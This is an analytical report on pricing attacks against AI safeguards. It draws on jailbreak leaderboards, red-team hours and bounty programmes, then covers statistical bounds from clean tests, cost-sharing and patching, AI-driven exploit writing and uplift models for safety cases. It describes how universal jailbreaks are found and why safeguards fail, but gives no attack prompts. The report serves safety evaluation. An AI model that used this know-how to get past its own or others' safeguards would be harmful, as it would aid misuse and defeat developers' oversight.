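In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimated the cost in dollars of defeating the safeguards of four leading models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests reviewed by outside specialists, and half were simpler requests with an obviously harmful purpose. An automated grader counted an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of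 the harmful details the testers had listed in advance.

The attacks were combinations of 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which allow more than 100 million combinations. Software drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Running all of them on every request would have taken over two million queries, so Timm and colleagues screened them first. An attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, before they ran it on all 72. They called it a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

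| Model | Jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one | Jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | 0 |

The expert's attacks worked far more often than random ones against the two weaker models. The success rate rose from 6% to 77% against Grok and from 2% to 46% against Gemini. An expert with this hit rate would need one or two tries to break Grok, so most of the cost would be the expert's time, which the dollar figures leave out. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. The expert's attacks also had a higher average success rate against Claude and GPT, but none was a universal jailbreak for either model.

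In the full study, the $58 is for a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. The random search found none for Grok in biology, so a would-be bioterrorist could not have bought a reliable jailbreak for $58 in this way. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), nevertheless describes the $58 as enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested".

The price also depends on how one does the accounting. Here are three figures for Grok in the cyber domain:

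| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found | $24 |
| Price an attacker who screens each attack on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on about 100 | $206 |
| Price an attacker who tests every attack on about 100 requests | $954 |

The last two methods include the cost of making sure a jailbreak is reliable. They also adjust for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are less of a weakness than ten different tricks. If ten equally good jailbreaks overlap by half, the formula counts them as 10² ÷ (10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8 separate jailbreaks, and multiplies the estimated cost by 5.5. All three methods estimate that Grok costs much less to jailbreak than Claude and GPT, but their estimates differ fortyfold. An author who compares one of these estimates with an attacker's budget should check which method produced it.

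None of the methods includes the cost of building FAR.AI's software, so Timm and colleagues warn that for an attacker without it, the figures show relative difficulty, not an absolute price. They also did not check whether the answers were correct, so the figures are the cost of getting detailed answers, which may be less than the cost of getting useful help.

### The $14,000 lower bound

Timm and colleagues found no successes for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they calculated the cost as if the sample had contained about three, the highest expected number consistent with finding none at 95% confidence. This gives $14,200. They write that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much to find it.

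This is too strong, because the calculation bounds only the average cost of a search, and some attackers will be lucky. If working jailbreaks are as common as the bound allows, someone who spends a tenth of the money, $1,420, has nearly a 10% chance of finding one.

The bound is also a poor way to compare models. It is $14,200 for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, whether or not the attacker screens the attacks first. According to the formula, it should vary with each developer's prices and with how many requests the attacker uses to test each attack. It is safer to conclude only that this kind of random search would probably cost thousands of dollars.

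Some of the zeros may be partly due to grader errors. People checked a sample of the grader's decisions and found that it had missed 24% of successful answers overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successful answers at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Grader errors can't be the whole explanation, since the expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. But they make the absence of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini less reassuring. The zeros for Claude and GPT are more reliable, because people checked 100 answers each from two earlier models by the same developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attacks.

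A larger gap is that the study excluded adaptive attacks, which query a model repeatedly and adjust to its responses. Timm and colleagues left them out because running these searches for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The study therefore didn't test the two models that passed it against the attacks that matter most for them.

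Those attacks may be within reach of a well-funded group. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost about $700,000, roughly 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 but within the $1 million budget RAND assumes for an OC3 operation. A developer whose safety argument covers such groups therefore can't rely on FAR.AI's lower bound.

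Experts had broken earlier versions of GPT-5.6's safeguards. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's documentation reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks before releasing the model, so FAR.AI tested a stronger system. But the Institute expected that further work would uncover similar methods, and FAR.AI's result doesn't contradict this, because its 1,500 attacks were chosen in advance.

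FAR.AI plans to update the results as developers release new models. Prices can change a lot from one version to the next, and the change can differ between domains. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards in hours. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. For the older one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on biological misuse requests. For the newer one, the red team needed more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and had to invent a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer. Even so, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had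 tested.

The increase is progress for those two models, but it doesn't show that safeguards in general become forty times stronger every six months. The Institute doesn't name the models, and safeguards differ widely between developers at any one time. Davies gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different companies, so some of the fortyfold difference could reflect differences between companies rather than change over time. More capable models also aren't automatically more resistant to attacks. Using data from a public attack competition, the Institute found almost no correlation between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097, so one explains about a tenth of the variation in the other). The Institute attributes stronger safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

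Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". If finding a jailbreak were pure luck, with the same chance of success in every minute of work, a single success after seven hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. If the other model was broken after ten minutes, the true ratio between the averages could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. Real searches involve less luck, and the need to invent a new jailbreak is good evidence that the newer model was harder to break. But a developer should not rely heavily on the exact number of hours from one search. Having several people attack the model separately, and publishing all their times, would give a much better idea of how long the luckiest attackers might need.

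Converting hours to money allows a comparison with an attacker's budget. At an assumed $150 an hour, seven hours of the expert's time cost $1,050. A lone attacker with OC2's $10,000 could pay that several times over, so money is unlikely to be what stops them, though they would still have to find a willing expert.

### Anthropic's 4,720 hours

In an older test, from early 2025, no attacker succeeded, but Anthropic could still estimate how much effort had failed. It had built classifiers to screen both the questions to its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and the answers, and it invited 405 people to attack them. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they worked for 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even at the half-detail threshold.

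The test favoured the attackers in some ways. Anthropic told them how the system worked, and for most of the programme it told them which of their answers had passed and let them try again. But the pay was modest, at $95,000 in total or about $20 per estimated hour, and participants could collect it at the half-detail threshold, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

The prototype was also too strict to release, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so a measure of attacker effort means little unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests the same safeguards block. Anthropic later built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but tested it with automated attacks and did not repeat the 4,720 hours of human effort.

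One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic therefore did not count it as a defeat of the classifiers. That makes sense for judging the classifiers, but a safety case for a product would have to count it, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

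The AI Security Institute has since worked with Anthropic on these classifiers too. Davies says it found a number of attacks and helped fix them. He does not say how many were universal, but there were clearly still attacks to find after the clean result in early 2025.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent tries and all of them fail. If each try has a chance p of success, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. At any higher success rate, 1,000 straight failures would be less than 5% likely, so the testers can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For n tries that all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

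A rate of 0.3% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once:

| Attacker's tries | Highest chance of at least one success that the test leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

These figures are upper limits. The true chance may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show it. The last row follows from the method, because at a rate of 0.3% the testers had only a 5% chance of failing all 1,000 times, so an attacker who tries as often at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test is reassuring only about attackers who make far fewer tries than the testers. To show that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, the testers would need about 30,000 clean tries.

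The same arithmetic applies to people. If the 183 participants in Anthropic's test are treated as independent tries averaging 26 hours each, the upper limit on each person's chance of success is 1.6%. In the full form of the claim, B is 26 hours of work by someone like the participants and p is 1.6%. That limit is useful for one attacker, but if 100 such attackers work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds could still be as high as 80%.

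The testers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 in FAR.AI's random search, but an upper limit of 0.3% on their share still allows for up to 300,000 among the 100 million possible combinations.

### When tries are not independent

Red-teamers' tries are rarely independent, because they read the same forums, start with the same ideas and vary whatever looks promising. If 1,000 tries are minor variations on 50 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 50 independent tries. The upper limit on the success rate then rises from 0.3% per try to about 6% per idea, and an attacker with 20 new ideas could have up to a 70% chance of success.

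FAR.AI avoided this problem by drawing its 1,000 attacks at random. Even if many of them resemble one another, the sample gives a valid limit on the share of the collection that works. But the limit applies only to an attacker who draws from the same collection in the same way. The expert who picked from it more carefully succeeded 12 times as often against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. The limit also doesn't cover an attacker with an idea that isn't in the collection.

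Persistence can also gain an attacker little if the tries are similar, as when someone repeats one bad idea 1,000 times. Attackers who learn from their failures are much more dangerous. Suppose that a person's chance of success is 0.001% on the first try, 0.002% on the second, and so on, reaching 1% on the thousandth. If a developer hires 100 testers who make ten tries each, there is about a 95% chance that all of them fail. A single attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, because most of those tries come after a lot of practice. The developer would therefore learn almost nothing about this attacker from its testers' 1,000 failures.

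There is some evidence that adapting helps attackers. The networking company Cisco tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with attacks lasting several turns. The success rate rose from 3% to 25% against GPT-5.4 and from 2% to 11% against Claude Opus 4.5 when the attacks were longer, though three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better. Over two years of testing, Davies saw the Institute's attackers develop more sophisticated methods every time the defenders made progress. Attackers who share jailbreaks or automate the search for them can also learn from one another's failures.

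A reviewer therefore cannot judge a test by its number of tries or hours alone. They also need to know how long each tester worked and whether testers could build on earlier attempts. Ten testers who work for 100 days each are a better model of a patient attacker than 1,000 testers who work for one day each, although both groups work 1,000 days in total. But ten people are a small sample. If all ten fail, each similar attacker could still have up to a 26% chance of success under the rule.

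## How attack costs fall through reuse and AI, and how defenders raise them

A red team's hours show what an attack costs the first person who manages it. Later attackers can pay far less, because they can copy what the first one found. If n attackers share a discovery, the average cost to each is

*F/n + m,*

where F is the cost of the discovery and m is what each attacker spends on using it.

Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak costs $100,000 and 1,000 people end up with it. Each person's share of the discovery cost is $100, so even an OC1 amateur with $1,000 could afford to get past the safeguards, as long as m is no more than $900. A safety case that compared the full $100,000 with OC2's budget of $10,000 would wrongly conclude that a lone attacker could not afford to.

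Attackers can split the cost unequally. Someone who publishes a jailbreak to show off pays all of F, so everyone else pays only m. Someone who sells 1,000 copies at $200 each makes a profit of $100,000. As with stolen weights, the person who finds the jailbreak may not be the one who does the harm, so a safety case can't ignore skilled people just because they have no interest in weapons.

Sharing jailbreaks also makes attackers more likely to succeed or fail together. If 100 people work independently and each has a 1% chance of success, there is very little chance that more than a few succeed. If all 100 are waiting for the same jailbreak, and there is a 1% chance that somebody finds it, either all of them succeed or none do. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but in the second the developer has to be ready for 100 successes at once.

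### Advantages for attackers and defenders

An attacker often needs only one weakness, so the developer has to fix them all. If a system has 20 weaknesses and the developer has an independent 95% chance of fixing each, the chance of fixing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Attackers can also choose the model that costs least to attack among those good enough for their purpose, and FAR.AI's test found very large differences in cost between leading models. Some attackers may not need to defeat any safeguards if they are willing to wait for open-weight models to catch up. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

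Attackers who need many answers have to avoid detection many times. If each harmful request carries a 5% risk of a ban, an attacker who needs 20 answers has a 36% chance of getting them all from one account.

Bans and identity checks raise m. If a developer bans each account after five harmful requests, and a new account with a convincing identity costs $50, an attacker who needs 100 answers has to buy 20 accounts, so m is $1,000. For the 1,000 people who share the $100,000 jailbreak, each person's share of the discovery cost is only $100. Doubling F would therefore add $100 to each person's cost, while doubling the price of an account would add $1,000. A developer should concentrate on raising m if it is worried about crowds of amateurs, and on raising F if it is worried about a single rich attacker.

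Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. Constant bans would slow the red team down and make its results erratic, so in their main test the red-teamers keep their accounts, and the developer adds time to their scores whenever it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks. Experts have to estimate the effort needed for methods that are illegal to test, which presumably include using stolen identities. This is a serious gap, because criminals will use whichever method takes the least effort, legal or not.

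Bounties reduce n. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example pays people who report jailbreaks, and also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend. The developer needs only one copy. If a jailbreak is sold openly for $200, the developer can buy it and fix the weakness, which ruins the seller's business. A careful seller will therefore sell only to trusted customers, and so will have fewer buyers. A bounty is less likely to attract people who could earn more elsewhere. Anthropic's $15,000 reward in 2025 would not have covered a $100,000 search, though it might have tempted someone who found a jailbreak by luck.

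Secrecy about detection raises F, because attackers learn less from a failure if they don't know what gave them away. The participants in Anthropic's 2025 test knew which of their answers had passed, but a real attacker may find out only that an account has stopped working. Details of a detection system can leak, though, and F would then fall without the developer noticing.

### How fast patching limits sharing

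The number of people who can use a jailbreak depends on how long it keeps working. Suppose that one person finds the $100,000 jailbreak and that the number of people who have it doubles every day until the developer fixes the weakness:

| Days until the fix | People with the jailbreak | Each person's share of F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $50,000 |
| 3 | 8 | $12,500 |
| 5 | 32 | $3,125 |
| 7 | 128 | $781 |
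| 10 | 1,024 | $98 |

Fixing the weakness after five days instead of ten raises the average share 32-fold, although F stays the same. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on jailbreaks flagged by its classifiers, posted online or submitted by bounty hunters.

The 24 hours start only when the developer learns of the jailbreak. A well-funded attacker who tells nobody pays the full $100,000 but may use the jailbreak for months. A fix can also be too narrow. If attackers can get around it with a small variation that costs $1,000 to find, the next jailbreak has an F of $1,000. Fast patching doesn't help with stolen weights, since the thief can keep running the old version.

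Developers of AI services still have an advantage over most software makers. Their safeguards run on their own servers, so an update protects every user at once. Ordinary software stays vulnerable until its users install the fix, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. Companies often have to test a fix first and shut systems down to install it (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026).

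### Does offence always win?

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars lean towards thinking that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but there is no consensus. If attackers always had the advantage, a developer could do little but hope that their budgets stayed small.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the answer depends on how much both sides invest. In their model, a system has N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and removes D of them, also at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

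*A × (N − D)/N,*

for values of A and D up to N. If N is 100 and both sides always make the same effort, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search harder, the attacker benefits at first, because two random searches rarely find the same flaws. Later the defender benefits, because few flaws are left that it hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as an increase in both sides' effort, so AI could favour attackers for a while and defenders in the end. A head start also helps the defender. If the defender finds 50 flaws before the attacker has found 10, only five of the attacker's ten are usable, instead of nine.

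Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient, but not necessary, for this pattern. The conditions are that fully covering a weak point stops attacks there, that the defender can eventually cover every weak point, that the attacker can exploit gaps until then, and that the overall attack fails if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors surrounding a ship would get in one another's way and risk friendly fire. Each interceptor also has some chance of missing, so more missiles on both sides help the attacker. If one missile in ten gets through, 10 missiles score one hit and 100 score ten, even if the defender also fires ten times as many interceptors.

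It is unclear whether AI safeguards are more like software or missile defence. A developer that fixes jailbreaks one by one may never run out of them, because there are so many ways to phrase a request. A classifier that misses a fixed share of attacks will let more through as attackers try more often. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but every new AI model may bring its own. A developer that expects to benefit from the later, defensive stage therefore needs evidence that jailbreaks are becoming harder to find.

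Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues for comparing the value of a particular operation, minus its cost, for each side, rather than generalising about cyberspace as a whole. By her analysis, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The biggest expense was intelligence about how the centrifuges worked, much of which was not stored on any computer. In her view, attackers often succeed because their goals are simpler and because organisations manage their defences badly, though defenders can change how they manage them.

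But Slayton also finds that both sides valued Iran's programme so highly that the operation was worth its cost to each of them. A determined state may therefore attack even if the attack costs more than the defence against it. So a developer can't use her comparison to exclude a state from its safety case merely because the attack would be expensive.

Both accounts reject the claim that offence always wins. Slayton argues that whether offence or defence has the advantage depends on the operation, and Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it can change as spending grows, even for a single kind of attack. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, goes further and argues that automation by AI helps cyber defence more than offence, because attacks require creative deception. The evidence from 2026 makes it hard to be that confident about the short term.

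### What AI does to the price of an attack

To use a software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. AI has made the second step cheaper. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If the two models made the same number of attempts at the same price, the cost per exploit fell about ninetyfold. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so a real attack would have been harder.

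A few months later, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, measured the cost in dollars. They gave 21 published Windows fixes, without the source code, to Mythos Preview. It produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in fees, or about $2,000 per exploit. They estimate that it would have finished all eight before any computer in a typical managed fleet had received the fix. In an older analysis they cite, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has already moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

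The evidence that AI has made flaws cheaper to find is less clear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and writing exploits separately. On about fifteen tests combined, mostly of exploit-writing, it puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations also rose, reaching 3.6 times the 2025 level by May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. If spending rose by the same factor, the cost per flaw didn't change.

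Epoch AI also reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined. Its reports on other software contained few false alarms. That may be the more important reduction in effort, because people have to check each report.

Measured prices for finding flaws vary enormously with the target:

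- *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports spending about eight cents per working exploit on packages of JavaScript code. This counts only the packages where the search succeeded.
- *Revelio* describes a $300 search of nine open-source projects that found 14 security problems, or about $21 each.
- Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on 1,000 runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found a serious flaw that was 27 years old and several dozen lesser problems.

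The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the 1,000 runs would succeed. Someone who wanted to find that flaw should have budgeted closer to $20,000. All these figures cover computing or model fees and leave out the time of the people who built the software around the model.

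Cheaper exploits also put more targets at risk. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that the cost of developing an exploit hardly depends on how many people use the software, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Suppose a program has 20 users and an attacker could steal $1,000 from each. No attacker would spend $50,000 on an exploit for it, but many would spend $2,000. Owners of obscure systems can no longer assume that their systems aren't worth attacking.

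When an exploit gets cheaper, the cost of the whole attack falls by a smaller proportion. Xiao and colleagues note that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. If the exploit and the other steps each used to cost $50,000, cutting the exploit's cost to $2,000 reduces the total only from $100,000 to $52,000. Applying the exploit's twenty-five-fold fall to the whole attack would greatly exaggerate the change.

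AI is taking over some of those other steps too. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the AI Security Institute in May 2026, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 the Institute had estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview also completed both of the Institute's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. Nobody was defending those networks, and the model started with access to them, so the results don't show what it would cost to break into a well-run company.

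Attacks on safeguards can also be automated. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Criminals have not yet taken full advantage of the lower prices. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* reports figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days, still far longer than the hours Mythos Preview needed. About 23% of the flaws were attacked on or before the day of disclosure, so the fastest attackers are much quicker than the median.

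### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

A human expert had come close two years earlier. Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, by an engineer who helped to audit PHP in 2024, recalls that the audit reported two problems in the same part of the code but classed one of them as a mere crash. In 2026 three teams independently turned that defect into a working attack within six weeks. The code had not changed, but examining it had become much cheaper. (Tolmo sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion.)

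Garfinkel and Dafoe predict that defenders gain when both sides tend to find the same flaws, because each flaw the defender removes is then more likely to be one the attacker has. But their model assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Pearlman (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that in early August, researchers at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a way to take over machines running PHP. The fix took about ten weeks and involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code. During that time, anyone else who found the same flaws could use them.

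*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, three days before details of the flaws leaked. Either word had already spread privately or the attackers had found the flaws themselves. Large-scale attempts began soon after the release, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

When finding a flaw takes little effort and fixing it takes ten weeks, faster discovery alone doesn't make a system safer. A developer that relies on AI to find weaknesses should therefore state in its safety case how long it takes to fix them.

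### Updating the assumed budget

A safety case can become wrong because the price of an attack changes, even if attackers have no more money and the system stays the same. To account for this, its author can keep the attacker's assumed budget fixed, re-estimate what it buys, and set a date for the next estimate.

The assumed budget should change only for inflation or new evidence about what attackers have and are willing to spend. If an author raises the budget because AI has made attackers more capable, and also lowers the estimated cost of an attack for the same reason, they count the same change twice.

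To re-estimate what the money buys, the author should price each step of the attack again, using the cheapest option open to that attacker. That could be hiring an expert, paying for a model, buying a finished jailbreak or switching to a rival's weaker product. Other parts of the budget, such as the limit on skill, may need rewriting too. RAND's OC2 attacker has $10,000 and broad but not exceptional skill. With access to a model as good as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, that attacker could pay for five Windows exploits of the kind Xiao and colleagues measured. The limit on skill would then matter much less than it did when RAND wrote the definition.

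The date depends on how far the cost of an attack is above the budget and how fast it is falling. If an attack costs C, the attacker has B, and the cost halves every h months, the attacker will be able to afford it after

*h × log₂(C/B)* months.

Suppose an attack costs $80,000 and the assumed budget is $10,000. The cost has to halve three times to reach the budget, which takes 24 months if it halves every 8 months and about 14 months if it halves every 4.7 months. These two figures are the AI Security Institute's doubling times for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Using them as halving times for cost is only a rough assumption, because a model that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily cheaper to use.

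The review has to come earlier than that. Clymer and colleagues allow a month, as a placeholder, for the developer to notice a rising risk and correct it, which leaves 13 months. A new model may also be well ahead of the trend. Allowing for a jump of seven months, like the one Epoch AI estimates for Mythos Preview, leaves six months. A jump of 13 months, the top of Epoch AI's range, would leave no time. To guard against that, a developer needs a larger margin between C and B, or has to test continuously.

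Circumstances can change before even a well-chosen review date, so the author should also list what would trigger an earlier review, such as a leaked jailbreak, a much more capable model or a sharp fall in black-market prices. In Clymer and colleagues' approach, the red team keeps working after release and watches black markets and social media for new methods. If the red team's results suggest that the risk will soon exceed the threshold, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

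## Turning attack cost into risk at different budgets

A red team can show that safeguards add ten weeks to an attack, but the developer still has to work out how many attackers would put in that extra time. Clymer and colleagues do this with an "uplift model", a set of equations that turns the effort needed to evade safeguards into expected harm per year. The result depends heavily on how persistent attackers are and how much time they can save by spending money.

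### The equations

The equations cover only novices with less than $30,000, and only attempts that last more than two weeks. For everyone else, the safety case relies on a separate claim that the assistant can't raise the risk above the threshold except by helping novices. The evidence for this claim is experts' reading of tests of the model's dangerous abilities. If the model also helps someone with $50,000, the safety case can be wrong even if the calculation for novices is flawless. This is a real worry for biological weapons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites expert estimates that the equipment alone would cost $10,000 to $100,000, so some serious attackers would need more money than these novices have.

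The equations use these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Experts |
| f(t) | How the time t that attackers will invest is distributed | Experts |
| p₀(t) | Chance of success after time t without the model | Experts |
| p₁(t) | The same chance with the model but no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
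| p₂(t) | The same chance with the model and its safeguards | Calculated |
| Q | Harmful requests per week that an attacker makes to a model without safeguards | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red team |

The expected damage per year without the model is

*R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt,*

and with the safeguarded model it is

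*R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt.*

Each integral is an average chance of success. It takes the chance of success after every possible length of time and weights it by the share of attackers who would invest that much time. The uplift is the difference between the two:

*U = R₂ − R₀.*

The developer compares U with the threshold. (The paper prints p₁ instead of p₀ in the formula for R₀, which must be a slip. With p₁ there, U could never be positive, so no safeguarded model would ever seem to add any risk.)

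The red team's result comes in through the last equation:

*p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q).*

Making r requests to an unprotected model takes r/Q weeks. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) weeks later.

### How persistent attackers are

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every attacker succeeds after a fixed amount of work, and not before. The numbers here and in the examples that follow are invented. An attacker who needs 100 answers and makes ten requests a week succeeds in 10 weeks with an unprotected model. If safeguards add four hours of work to each request, they add 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks, so the attacker needs 20 weeks. Without any model, the attacker needs 40 weeks.

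Each integral is now the share of attackers willing to work for that long. The table compares two assumptions about this share. In the slow drop-off, the share still working after t weeks is 2/t. In the fast drop-off, it is exp(−(t − 2)/4). Both start at 100% at two weeks, the minimum length of an attempt.

| Time needed | Slow drop-off | Fast drop-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks (model without safeguards) | 20% | 13.5% |
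| 20 weeks (model with safeguards) | 10% | 1.1% |
| 40 weeks (no model) | 5% | Under 0.01% |

The same safeguards halve the risk in one case and cut it to about a twelfth in the other, although the red team would report the same evasion cost in both.

If there are ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people, the slow drop-off gives 1,000 expected deaths a year with the safeguarded model. Since 500 of those would occur without the model, U is 500. The fast drop-off gives a U of about 110. A developer whose threshold for U is 300 deaths a year could release the model under the fast drop-off but not the slow one.

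The evidence favours the slow drop-off. Righetti estimated how long lone terrorists would keep trying to make a biological weapon, using case studies of earlier plots, a survey of experts and forecasters, and data on diets and New Year's resolutions. His best guess is that each doubling of the time halves the number who carry on, as 2/t does, with a 90% range of 35% to 70% carrying on. Safeguards that double the work would then cut successes by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.9, far less than twelve.

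Survey respondents expected a larger share of the remaining attackers to give up each time the duration doubled. They thought about 35% of attackers would last three months, 15% six months, 5% a year and 1% two years. By these estimates, a little over half of those still going at three months would give up by six months, and four fifths of those still going at one year would give up by two years, a fivefold fall that is still well short of twelvefold.

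Past plots are an uncertain guide to how long attackers will persist. About half of the American terrorist plots described earlier lasted more than 95 days and about a quarter lasted more than 285, so tripling the time roughly halved the number of plots that lasted that long. But someone who gives up after a month is rarely noticed, as Righetti points out, so records of known plots probably overstate how persistent attackers are. He also notes, though, that people who choose biological weapons may be more motivated than other terrorists.

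Risk also depends on whether evasion takes time on every request or only once. In the example, the ten extra weeks are spread over 100 requests, whereas a universal jailbreak that took ten weeks to find would add the same ten weeks to a project of any length. Many of the attackers who matter have long projects. Using the survey's median answers, Righetti calculates that, without more advanced AI, 63% of the expected successes among people with a science degree come from those who invest at least a year. Under the slow drop-off, lengthening a 52-week project to 62 weeks would stop only 16% of the people who would otherwise have finished it, compared with 92% under the fast one.

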